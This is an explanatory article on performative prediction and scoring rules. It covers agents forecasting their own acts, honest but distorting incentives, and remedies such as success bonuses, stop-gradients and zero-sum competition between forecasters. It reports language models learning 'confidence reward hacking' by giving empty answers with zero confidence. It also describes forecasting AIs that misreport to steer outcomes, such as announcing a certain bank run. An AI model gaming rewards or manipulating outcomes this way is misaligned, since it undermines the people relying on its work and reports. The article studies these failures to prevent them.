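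Commenters object that someone can know exactly what they will do and still wish they would do something else. One of them, Donald Hobson, describes a person as two agents sharing a skull. One writes blog posts about getting things done, and the other likes lying in bed and has at least partial control of the body. Predicting this behaviour doesn't stop it. The post's author answers that a correct decision procedure would, by definition, choose the best act. Another commenter asks how that would turn the two agents into one.

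The objection is right. A person who gives herself a 95% chance of staying in bed, and does so on 95% of mornings, predicts her behaviour very well but may regret staying in bed every time. Better self-knowledge could help her if she had several self-confirming forecasts and could choose the best one, as FixDT recommends, but whether she has several depends on f, not on how well she predicts.

The post's use of Löb's theorem is also doubtful. The theorem requires a proof of "if P is provable, then P", but the self-confidence example supports only "if I believe P, P becomes more likely". A belief isn't a proof, and confidence can help without guaranteeing success, as with James's climber.

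Meeting the condition also wouldn't leave the agent free to choose its beliefs. If it could prove "if my success is provable, I will succeed", it would have to conclude that it will succeed. If it could also prove the matching statement about failure, it would also conclude that it will fail, and its beliefs would be inconsistent. So the theorem can't describe a consistent agent that could go either way, which is the case the post is meant to explain.

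The post acknowledges the risk of contradictory beliefs, but argues that the agent reaches these conclusions only eventually and can choose its beliefs in the meantime. This argument is about agents like the logical inductors in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which take time to recognise what is provable. But a delay in noticing that a statement is provable doesn't make its opposite an equally good belief.

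### What survives without certainty

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) reports Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. Suppose we replace "provable" with "at least 95% likely". When A and "A implies B" are both provable, so is B, but when each is 95% likely, B is only guaranteed to be at least 90% likely, so the proof of the theorem no longer works. The man in Leap, whose chance of crossing the chasm equals his credence that he will cross it, can know that any credence he adopts would be accurate, yet logic doesn't force a particular one on him.

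Demski and colleagues use this freedom to sketch conditions under which an agent would trust its later choices enough not to rewrite itself. The agent's probabilities can still trap it in a worse choice. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice and presses again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it considers one choice at a time, it presses green only if it thinks the other choice has more than a one-in-three chance of being green. An agent that expects red therefore presses red, and its forecast comes true. One of their results requires assuming that the agent avoids such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".

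The five-and-ten problem can also arise when the agent is uncertain. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that is 95% sure it faces the problem can still go through the usual spurious reasoning about the case in which it does. An agent that allows for hardware faults can treat every action as possible, but it may still predict their effects badly. Suppose an agent would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly because it would then be malfunctioning, so it always turns left. Its forecast of its own behaviour is accurate, but it has learned nothing about the road on the right.

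Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs to avoid the Löbian obstacle. Fallenstein and Soares note that it falls into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form. Ordinary doubt does give an agent some motive to act. In the example where pressing the button takes effort, an agent that is 95% sure a later self will press it has an expected gain of 5 from pressing now, for an effort of 1, so it presses. But an agent can put the job off without being certain. At 99.5%, its expected gain would be only 0.5, so it would wait.

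## Scoring an agent on forecasts of its own actions

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, is guaranteed to reward honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. If an agent chooses both its forecast and its actions, and takes into account all the downsides for itself, it still does best by forecasting honestly, but the score also changes how it acts.

### Honest reports and distorted conduct

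Suppose an agent chooses a plan for when it will act, such as "run unless I feel ill". The plan gives it a chance p of acting and is worth V to it, counting every benefit and cost except the score. The agent reports a forecast r and loses k times its Brier score. Its expected payoff is

V − k(r − p)² − kp(1 − p).

The report r appears only in the middle term, which is zero when r = p and negative otherwise. So whatever plan the agent chooses, its best report is p, the plan's actual chance of success.

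With an honest report, the payoff is V − kp(1 − p). The second term penalizes unpredictability. The penalty is zero for a plan that is certain to succeed or certain to fail, and largest for a plan with a 50% chance of success. The agent will therefore give up some of V to make itself more predictable. It also has no reason to abandon the plan after reporting, because if another plan did better with the same report, the agent would already have chosen it.

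In the logistic model built for this reference, an accuracy stake can lead the agent to act almost every day or almost never. With b = 0.5, s = 1 and no stake, the agent acts whenever the day's random cost is below 0.5, which happens on 62% of days. With a stake of k = 4, its best plan is to act on about 99% of days, including some when the cost of acting exceeds the benefit by as much as 3.9. If b is −0.5 instead, the agent acts on 38% of days without the stake and about 1% with it, and it passes up some days when acting would bring a net gain of as much as 3.9.

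Excluding the score, the value of the first agent's plan falls from 0.97 to 0.56 a day, and the value of the second's falls from 0.47 to 0.06. Both agents report honestly and are well calibrated, so an employer who looked only at their forecasts would see nothing wrong. A smaller stake does less harm. With k = 1, the first agent's chance of acting rises only to 72%, and the second's falls only to 28%.

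The logarithmic score has a similar effect. Its expected penalty for an honest forecast is k times the entropy of p,

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and about 0.69 when p is one half. With b = 0.5 and k = 1, this penalty moves the agent all the way from 62% to 100%.

The agent keeps reporting honestly only because it takes the downsides of its own actions into account. A forecaster who leaves those downsides to someone else may do better by misreporting.

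### Failing on purpose

The easiest way to be predictable is often to do nothing. An agent that tries to finish an essay may run into trouble, but it can get a perfect Brier score by forecasting a 0% chance of finishing and then not trying.

A commenter raises this objection in *Using Prediction Book (or other prediction software) for motivation*, an online discussion of a site where people record forecasts. The commenter adds that people who wouldn't fail deliberately might still be tempted to forecast slightly too low, because they can always do worse than they are able to. To avoid the problem completely, they would have to care infinitely more about succeeding than about predicting correctly, and then they would have no reason to predict.

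Two other participants had recorded forecasts of their own tasks and noticed little or no effect on their motivation. One of them thought optimistic forecasts might help someone who badly wanted to be well calibrated. But such a person would also be the most tempted to fail on purpose after a pessimistic forecast.

The commenter is right about the temptation, but a modest reward for succeeding can be enough for people to resist it, even if they don't care infinitely more about success.

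### Paying for success as well

Suppose the agent gets one point for succeeding and still pays the Brier penalty, with k = 1. The extra point doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still best. An honest agent can expect

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so a higher chance of success is always better, and failing on purpose earns nothing. The table compares this reward with two others that also give one point for success.

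| Chance of success | Brier penalty | Double Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic penalty, the expected reward is p − H(p), which is negative for any chance of success p between zero and about 65%. Certain failure earns zero, so an agent that can't do better than 65% should make sure it fails. With the double Brier penalty, the expected reward is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative for any chance of success between zero and 50%, so certain failure is the better choice in that range.

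These rewards differ in what the agent earns by succeeding after a low forecast. With the single Brier penalty, success after a forecast of q earns 1 − (1 − q)² and failure earns −q². Success therefore earns 2q more than failure, a difference that is never negative. With the logarithmic penalty, an agent that forecasts 1% and then succeeds gains one point for the success but loses 4.6 for the forecast, whereas if it fails it loses almost nothing.

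A bonus of k for succeeding is always enough to offset a penalty of k times the Brier score. No finite bonus is always enough for the logarithmic score, because the penalty for succeeding grows without limit as the forecast approaches zero. If the rules don't allow forecasts below 1%, though, a bonus of about 4.6k is enough.

Rewarding success doesn't restore the behaviour the agent would have chosen without a score. Under the p² reward, raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. An agent that dislikes effort will therefore neglect hard tasks and work on those it would probably have finished anyway.

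In the logistic model with k = 4, no bonus makes it best for the agent to choose a chance between about 15% and 85%, because from anywhere in that range it can gain by moving towards one extreme or the other. This may suit an employer who only wants the job done, but not a runner who wants to run on the days when running is good for her.

### Training language models to state their confidence

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model to give a confidence level with its answers. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that received a high reward. If the reward is one point for a correct answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and models tend to become overconfident.

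In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models to give an answer followed by the probability that it was correct. They rewarded each model with one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score. The answer stands in for the agent's behaviour, since a model can choose to give its best guess or an answer certain to be wrong. They proved that a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its actual chance of being correct. They also proved that other proper scoring rules work if the bonus for a correct answer is at least as large as the extra penalty for being right, rather than wrong, after a low forecast.

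The comparison with a person's forecasts is inexact because the model states its confidence after answering, too late to affect that answer. Its stated confidence affects later answers through training, which reinforces whatever combinations of answer and confidence score well.

Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model. One set of questions came from HotpotQA, where answering requires facts from two paragraphs. In two thirds of the training questions, Damani and colleagues removed one or both of those paragraphs so that the model would often be unsure. The table shows how models performed on HotpotQA after training with different rewards. The calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it was right.

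| Reward | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| Brier score only | 0% | 0.00 |
| Brier score only, without training the answers | 62.0% | 0.08 |

Adding the Brier score made the model far better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy. Similarly, on maths problems, the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed. On six sets of questions that the HotpotQA model hadn't trained on, its error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the model trained for correctness alone. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

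The model in the fourth row had already learned to answer accurately when Damani and colleagues began rewarding it for the Brier score alone. It then learned the strategy of forecasting 0% and failing on purpose, giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, which earned a perfect score. For the fifth row, they applied the same reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states the confidence. The reward no longer shaped the answers, so accuracy didn't collapse.

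They also tested the logarithmic score on a simpler task. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. With the logarithmic score, the model soon did this nearly every time. With the Brier score, it made real predictions and was right 34% of the time.

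This matches the theory, since a 34% chance of being right is far below the 65% at which an honest attempt beats sure failure. But the prompt allowed the model to answer "−1" if it was very unsure, which made the strategy easy to find. On HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues saw no sign that the model trained with the logarithmic score was failing on purpose. They suggest that deliberate failure depends on the questions and the size of the model.

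Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, did find it on practical question sets. They call it "confidence reward hacking" and report that it can be selective, with a model giving up on only some questions. Selective failure could lower accuracy by too little to notice, so the HotpotQA result is less reassuring than it looks.

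Tan and colleagues also give a test for any reward that makes honest confidence the best policy. When the stated confidence is close to zero, a correct answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. A reward of one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score, passes because both answers then earn about 0. The reward fails if the Brier score is doubled, because a correct answer then earns about −1 and a wrong one about 0.

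A reward can pass this test even if its penalty for overconfidence has no limit. In one example, a correct answer with confidence c earns c, and a wrong one earns c + ln(1 − c). A wrong answer given with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points, but a correct answer given with 1% confidence still earns 0.01.

They connect these rewards to a quiz proposed by Kalai and colleagues, in which a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses three points, so answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 75%. Nobody gains by answering wrongly on purpose, because "I don't know" is always available and loses no points.

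Suppose a model states its confidence once, and the examiner uses it to decide whether the model would have answered in each of many quizzes with different values of t. The model does best by stating its true confidence, and it still never gains by being wrong. One minus the Brier score is a weighted average of the scores on these quizzes, with more weight on quizzes with low t. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that passes their test is an average of this kind, plus fixed amounts that are at least as high for correct answers as for wrong ones.

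Rewards that pass the test can still lead to different errors. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the models tended to err in the direction their reward penalised less.

### Forecasting how long a job will take

Workers often have to forecast when they will finish a job, rather than whether they will. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) considers a worker who shares her knowledge about a job with a manager. The manager forecasts how long the job will take, and then the worker does it. She can't finish sooner than her best effort allows, but she can work slowly or pretend she hasn't finished.

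Suppose the company rewards the manager for accuracy and gives the worker points equal to twice the forecast time minus the actual time, both in days. If the manager forecasts four days and the job takes four, the worker gets 4 points. If they agree on a forecast of eight days and the worker takes eight, she gets 8 points and the manager's forecast is still perfect. The worker also has a reason to hide any information that would shorten the forecast.

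Bacon and colleagues identify the scoring rules that prevent this. Both people's scores must make the expected completion time the best forecast, and finishing later must never raise the worker's score or the pair's combined score. For a job that takes at most ten days, one suitable score is

(10 − t)² − (t − r)²,

where t is the actual time and r the forecast. The first term rewards speed and the second penalises error. If the forecast is six days and the worker finishes in four, she gets 36 − 4 = 32 points by saying so. If she waits until the sixth day, her forecast is perfect but she gets only 16. The reward for speed has the same purpose as the point for success in the p² reward, which is to ensure that she never gains by doing worse.

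The result assumes that the worker doesn't mind working at full effort, or that her pay and prospects already give her enough reason to do it. If neither is true, the forecast can still distort what she does. Under the score above, finishing a day sooner earns her 20 − 2r points, which is 16 after a forecast of two days and 2 after a forecast of nine. A worker who needs 5 points to make up for a day's hurry will therefore hurry if she forecast two days but not if she forecast nine.

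The worker may also choose what to forecast. Bacon and colleagues let her split a job into parts and receive a score for each. Under a version of their rule that never gives negative scores, she always splits a job into two parts if their durations are independent, because she collects an extra score. The company's forecasts become no more accurate, because the time one part takes doesn't help predict the time the other will take. If the score for a part can be negative and the company pays a fixed bonus for the whole job, she may choose to split it only when the parts are similar enough for the first to show how long the second will take.

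Allowing her to revise her forecast during the job creates further problems. If the company averages the scores of all her forecasts, she can make a large number just before she finishes, when she knows the answer. If it asks for forecasts at fixed intervals, she may slow down to fit in one more. If it weights each forecast by how long it stood, she may linger over the parts she can predict best. Bacon and colleagues did not solve this problem.

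The work of Bacon and colleagues began with a system that IBM had used since 2009. Managers recorded how much effort they expected a software task to need, and the company compared this with the actual completion time and recognised the top scorers. The system met none of the conditions in the paper. The data contained hints that some workers and managers were colluding, but much of it was self-reported, so the researchers drew no strong conclusions from it.

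### Betting on oneself

A person can also give herself a stake in her own conduct by betting on it. Beeminder grew out of such a bet. In the summer of 2010, its two founders each promised to pay $2,000 to a friend or relative if they fell behind on a set of fitness and productivity goals, and they auctioned the right to receive the money. Bidding began at $10, and each contract sold for $65. If that was a fair price for a chance at $2,000, the buyers thought each founder had about a 3% chance of failing. Both founders met their goals.

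The 97% describes their chances with $2,000 at stake, and Beeminder's post says those chances would have been much lower without the money. The 97% may also be too high, since friends might not want to bid much for a chance to profit from a friend's failure.

A founder who has sold the contract must pay $2,000 if they fail, whatever the buyer paid, so selling it gives them no reason to fail, even if the buyer expects failure. But the founder can profit by misleading the buyer about the chance of failure. If the buyer thinks failure is 50% likely, the contract is worth $1,000 to them, and the founder can sell it, succeed and keep the money. An accuracy stake, such as scoring the founder's own forecasts with the Brier score, would reward honesty but could give the founder a reason to fail.

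A later contract put $600 at stake on the weight-loss goal of the writer's sister, Melanie. Her mother bought half, two other bidders bought a quarter each, and the market price implied a 2.5% chance that she would fail. She also succeeded. The auction used a complicated pricing rule because what people choose to pay for a share isn't a direct measure of what they believe. If three people are certain that a $1,000 contract will pay out, and each gets a share in proportion to what they put in, their best strategy is to put in about $222 each. The total of $667 would then suggest a 67% chance of a payout they all consider certain. Bidders therefore stated what the whole contract was worth to them, and the auction's pricing rule determined their payments.

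Beeminder now charges users for falling behind and pays them nothing for keeping up, which its post calls "infinitely bad odds". It no longer treats a missed target as a failed bet, because users will inevitably miss some targets and the charge is what they pay for motivation the rest of the time. It warns that users who see the charge as punishment may make excuses or set less ambitious goals. Setting an easier goal is another way to become more predictable, and an agent with a stake in the accuracy of its forecasts has the same reason to do it.

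The post also encourages people to create markets about their own behaviour on Manifold, a play-money prediction market in which the writer has invested. A "yes" share pays one unit if the person succeeds, and a "no" share pays one unit if she fails. If she owns 50 "yes" shares, she gains 50 units by succeeding, whatever the market's estimate of her chances. But owning "no" shares gives her a reason to fail. If they cost 0.2 units each, she could buy 100 for 20 units, fail on purpose and make a profit of 80.

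Other traders can have the same incentive. Melanie's mother would have received $300 if her daughter had failed, although nothing in the post suggests she tried to cause this. Another bidder might have tempted Melanie with cake. In a company, a trader who has bet that a project will be late may be able to delay it. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models how much manipulation to expect and how it affects prices. *Trading On A Rigged Game* (Chakraborty and Das) models markets in which traders influence the outcome but some of the people who decide it may not be trading.

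Removing the incentive for sabotage can be expensive. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies rules that never reward a forecaster for an act that harms the person paying for the forecasts. When the forecast is of success or failure, such a rule must pay the forecaster at least as much for success as for failure, whatever the forecast was. The p² reward does this. Bacon and colleagues note that they could have derived their rules from a more general version of this result.

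With many forecasters, each one who could make the project fail needs a large enough reward for success to remove the temptation to do so. Shi and colleagues show that, in the worst case, this protection multiplies the total cost by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. An ordinary prediction market can avoid this expense by paying traders only for improving on the previous forecast, so they share a single budget. But then a trader who raises the forecast chance of failure from 5% to 90% earns more if the project fails.

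## Scoring a forecaster who does not bear the cost of acting

An agent that weighs every downside of its own actions does best by forecasting honestly, even if the forecast influences what it does. This is no longer true when the forecaster cares only about the score and somebody else has to act. The two may be a manager and a worker, or the same person at different times. A runner who earns points on Sunday evening for forecasting Monday's run may give little weight to the discomfort of running in the cold the next morning.

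Suppose a manager forecasts whether a worker will finish a daily task, and loses part of his bonus in proportion to his Brier score. The worker follows the logistic model built for this reference, with b = 0.5, s = 1 and k = 1. She slightly favours doing the task and dislikes proving the manager's forecast wrong. The manager knows her response function f but bears none of the burden of the task. If he reports r, his expected penalty is again (r − f(r))² for inaccuracy plus f(r)(1 − f(r)) for unpredictability. The table gives rounded figures for several reports.

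| Manager's report | Chance that the worker finishes | Penalty for inaccuracy | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 67% | 0.005 | 0.222 | 0.226 |
| 72% | 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 77% | 0.007 | 0.178 | 0.185 |
| 94% | 80% | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.180 |
| 100% | 82% | 0.033 | 0.149 | 0.182 |

The self-confirming report is 72%, but the manager scores best by reporting about 94%, knowing that the worker will then finish only about 80% of the time. Even reporting 100% scores better than the honest report of 72%.

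The manager gains by exaggerating because the squared penalty for a small error is very small. If he raises his report from 72% to 73%, he loses about 0.00004 through inaccuracy, but the worker becomes slightly more likely to finish, which makes her more predictable and saves him about 0.0018. For an agent that also bore the worker's costs, her extra effort would cancel this gain, but the manager doesn't bear them. After a report of 94%, she finishes on some days when the cost exceeds the benefit by as much as 0.88.

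### How inaccurate the best report can be

Oesterheld and colleagues study this problem for a forecaster, either a human expert or an AI system, who knows f, although the person paying for the forecast doesn't. They call a report performatively optimal if it has the best expected score given its influence on the outcome, as the manager's report of 94% does.

They prove that no strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only honesty is best when forecasts have no influence) always makes a self-confirming report, or fixed point, the best one. For any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function f with no other fixed point under which a different report scores better. They also show that if f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth and varied family, there is zero probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is the best report.

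The manager's position at 72% shows why. At a fixed point, the inaccuracy of a tiny misreport barely worsens the score, so the forecaster gains by misreporting unless the report has no influence there or its influence doesn't affect the score. Under the Brier score, a small change in the chance of the outcome leaves the score unchanged only when that chance is 50%. To remove the incentive to misreport, a fixed point would have to be at 50% or where f is flat, and either would be a coincidence.

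The inaccuracy also has a limit. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast when the chance of the event is p. For two outcomes, the best report r satisfies

error ≤ (slope of f × slope of G) / curvature of G,

with each quantity measured at r and the slopes taken without their signs. The slope of f is the strength of the forecaster's influence. The slope of G is the reward for making the outcome more predictable, and the curvature of G determines how heavily the score punishes a misreport.

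For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), with slope 2p − 1 and curvature 2, so the error is at most the slope of f times the distance between the report and 50%. At the manager's report of 94%, f has a slope of about 0.32, and 0.32 × 0.44 is about 0.14, equal to the gap between 94% and 80%. If the slope of f never exceeds some L below 1, the distance between the report and the fixed point is at most the limit on the error divided by 1 − L. For the manager, L is 0.5, which gives a limit of 28 points, and the actual distance is 22.

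Oesterheld and colleagues calculated the best reports for straight-line response functions like Chan's. Suppose f has a slope of only 0.2 and a fixed point at 87.5%. The best report under the Brier score is then 100%, although the event will happen only 90% of the time. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst error is half the slope, so it can reach 25 percentage points. For steeper slopes the worst error shrinks, because f gets closer to f(q) = q and almost any report comes true. Under the logarithmic score, the error is at most about 0.22 times the slope, but it can still be large in terms of odds when the fixed point is close to 0% or 100%.

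They also generated 1,000 random linear response functions for forecasts with five possible outcomes, and found the best report for 948 of them within the time limit. The average distance between the report and the actual probabilities was 0.10, roughly the same as moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another. The average distance between the report and the fixed point was 0.15. Errors tended to be larger when the forecaster had more influence, but the position of the fixed point mattered more. These are toy functions, so the figures don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

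In the example of a newspaper forecasting a bank run, the three self-confirming forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%, have expected Brier penalties of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. But if the newspaper's AI forecasts a run with certainty, the chance of a run becomes 94.6% and the expected penalty is only 0.054. An AI designed only to minimise its expected Brier penalty would therefore announce a certain run, even though it could have truthfully forecast 10%.

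### Choosing a different scoring rule

With two outcomes, a scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if the slope of the response function f has a known limit. The rule's G must have a slope that is small compared with its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential function. If G(p) = e^(Kp), its slope divided by its curvature is 1/K everywhere. With K = 100 and a slope of f that is never more than 1, the best report is within one percentage point of the truth.

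But the stakes under this rule are very uneven. When K = 100, the penalty for a small misreport is about 17 million times as large if the true chance is two thirds as it is if the chance is one half. An employer would have to risk millions of dollars on some forecasts and less than a dollar on others. An AI trained with the rule might learn to forecast well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with this kind of guarantee has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. Chan had earlier found a simple class of scoring rules that avoid rewarding manipulation, but his result applies to his own model of influence, not to every f with a limited slope.

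A nearly accurate forecaster can also prefer one fixed point to another. The exponential rule always gives a higher score to an accurate forecast of a higher probability, so the newspaper's AI would choose a forecast near 90%. A mirror image of the rule would lead it to about 10% instead, so whoever chooses the rule would need to know that bank runs are bad.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every f with a given limit on its slope. When the forecaster has little influence, the smallest error that any rule can guarantee is at least proportional to that influence. With two outcomes, a report can err only by being too high or too low, and the rule can penalize both severely. A third outcome lets the forecaster misreport in one direction to move the outcome in another. For example, it might overstate one candidate's chances at the expense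 of a second because this makes a third candidate's victory more certain.

### Treating the outcome as fixed

A forecaster can also learn from outcomes without taking credit for influencing them. A report is performatively stable if no other report would score better against the probabilities it produces. The manager's 94% is not performatively stable, because it leaves the worker with an 80% chance, against which a report of 80% would score better. For a strictly proper score, the performatively stable reports are exactly the self-confirming ones.

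The manager can look for a stable report by repeated retraining, each time replacing his forecast with the frequency he observes. As with any repeated revision, the forecasts settle only if f isn't too steep near a fixed point.

An AI system can learn in smaller steps, usually by adjusting its model in whichever direction would have improved its score on the data. If the training program treats the outcome as given, the average adjustment under the Brier score is proportional to f(r) − r, which is zero at the manager's 72%. If the program also accounts for the report's effect on the outcome, it adds a term equal to the slope of f times (r − ½). This term is positive at 72%, so training continues to push the report up towards 94%. Programmers can leave this term out with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to ignore the report's effect on the outcome when calculating the adjustment.

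A stop-gradient removes the incentive to influence the outcome only if nothing else in training restores it. Oesterheld and colleagues note that many reinforcement learning methods reward a model for its whole score, including the part it gains by influencing the outcome. Developers might also run several training procedures and keep the one whose models score best, which favours models that influence the outcome even if each procedure uses a stop-gradient. A model could also pursue a different objective once it is in use.

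The fixed point that training reaches depends on the initial forecast, so the newspaper's AI could end up predicting either 10% or 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in this, because the AI isn't choosing a fixed point to serve a goal of its own. But what happens to the bank then depends on an arbitrary starting point.

Prediction markets weaken the incentive to misreport by dividing influence over the outcome among many traders. In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, each trader submits one forecast, the market publishes an average weighted by the traders' capital, and the outcome depends on that average. Under the Brier score, a trader with 1% of the capital has at most one hundredth of the usual incentive to misreport. If every trader is small, the market's forecast is nearly self-confirming. A large trader can still distort it, and then the small traders' own forecasts may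 be more accurate than the market's. The model assumes that everyone knows how the outcome depends on the market's forecast, that the traders reach an equilibrium, and that they can affect the outcome only by forecasting.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed scoring an AI's forecasts only when nobody reads them. Oesterheld and colleagues say this line of work has the AI predict "counterfactual worlds it cannot influence".

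Suppose the manager's company deletes one in twenty of his forecasts at random before the worker sees them, and pays him only for the deleted ones. When the worker sees no forecast, she has a 62% chance of finishing. The manager can't change that chance, so he does best to report it honestly. He doesn't know in advance which forecasts the company will delete, so he reports 62% every day.

But on the other nineteen days the worker reads the forecast, and her chance rises to 68%. The method gives an honest estimate of her chance without a forecast, which differs from her chance once she reads one. This difference grows with the forecast's influence on her. The method also works only if the company can observe the outcome on the unread days, and if what the manager writes doesn't affect which forecasts the company deletes. A person can't easily use the method on herself, because she still knows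 what she expects even if she hides the written forecast.

### Forecasting each option separately

Sometimes no forecast can be correct. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hospital that gives extra intensive care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. For one type of patient, the actual chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% leads to a 20% chance of death, and any other forecast leads to a 90% chance. A model that learns from outcomes would keep moving its forecast back and forth across the threshold. A model that maximises its Brier score instead forecasts exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, and 70% is the closest the forecast can get to 90% without triggering the extra care.

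The model could instead make two conditional forecasts, one for each treatment. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this guarantees that a correct forecast exists. This requires that, once we know the treatment, also knowing the forecast doesn't help us predict whether the patient will survive. The hospital's forecast affects the patient only through the treatment, so forecasts of 90% without extra care and 20% with it are correct whatever the doctors decide.

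If we have only a diagram of what influences what, this separation is necessary and sufficient to guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Without the separation, a correct forecast may still exist, as it does for the manager, but we can't tell this from the diagram alone.

Conditional forecasts are harder to use when people forecast their own acts. A runner who forecasts whether she will run can't usefully make the forecast conditional on her running. She could make it conditional on an earlier step, such as setting an alarm. But if she runs partly because she would be embarrassed to get her forecast wrong, the forecast still affects whether she runs after she sets the alarm.

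The Brier score can reward false conditional forecasts even when correct ones exist. In the hospital, correct forecasts lead the doctors to provide extra care, and the model's expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the model instead forecasts that extra care would raise the chance of death above 90%, the doctors withhold it. The model's forecast of 90% without extra care is then correct, and its expected penalty is only 0.09. The false forecast about extra care is never tested because the doctors don't provide it.

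The forecast for the chosen option can also be false. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives an example with two options whose chances of success are 50% and 25%. Near-honest forecasts lead the decision-maker to choose the first option, and the forecaster's penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster reports 40% for both, the decision-maker chooses the second option and the forecaster's expected penalty is 0.21, even though both forecasts are wrong.

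Boeken and colleagues prove that this problem affects essentially every ordinary scoring rule under which some outcomes are easier to forecast than others. If the decision-maker may respond to forecasts in any way, no such rule always rewards correct forecasts most, even when forecasts and outcomes are properly separated. A solution has to restrict the decision-maker's responses or score the forecaster on more than a single forecast and outcome.

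### Making forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to ask two or more models for conditional forecasts and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards always add up to zero. A model no longer gains by steering the doctors towards a more predictable treatment, because doing so would raise its rivals' scores as much as its own.

Suppose the doctors choose the treatment for which either of two models makes the most favourable forecast. If both models falsely report a 95% chance of death with extra care, the doctors withhold it and each model's reward is zero. If one model instead truthfully reported 20%, the doctors would provide extra care and the other model's false forecast would be scored against the outcome. The truthful model would gain about 0.56 and the other would lose the same amount. A model that exaggerated the benefits of withholding extra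 care would also lose, because the doctors would act on its forecast and the outcome would expose the error.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision-maker takes the best action and the forecasts for that action are honest. The rule doesn't require anyone to specify how good each outcome is, and among rules that don't require this, only zero-sum ones can guarantee honesty in this way.

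The main proof assumes that every model knows the true probabilities. A model with private information might have a reason to misreport, and Hudson leaves the general case for later work. Forecasts for unchosen options may also be inaccurate, though another model could gain from a large enough error. The decision-maker can encourage honesty about more options by sometimes choosing at random among those it is willing to try.

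The options also have to be specific enough to include the choices a forecast could influence. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a model might describe one so unfavourably that she orders something cheap there, which makes her enjoyment easier to predict. More specific options can make the list long, but Hudson shows that a decision-maker can search a long list efficiently by repeatedly comparing two groups of options.

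Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing the decision. Without competition, the models became better at predicting the outcome of whatever action the simulated user took, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing early. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy and the user's benefit continued to improve. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster than removing the reward for influence. These results are encouraging, but the simulation is far simpler than a hospital.

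### Paying for good decisions, or only for accuracy

If the decision-maker can say how good each outcome is, a single forecaster may be enough. A utility score rewards the forecaster in proportion to how good the outcome is. In the hospital example, the model could receive 1 point if the patient survives and 0 otherwise. This removes the incentive to mislead the doctors into withholding care, but it doesn't reward precision, since a forecast of 30% with extra care leads to the same treatment as the model's actual estimate of 20%.

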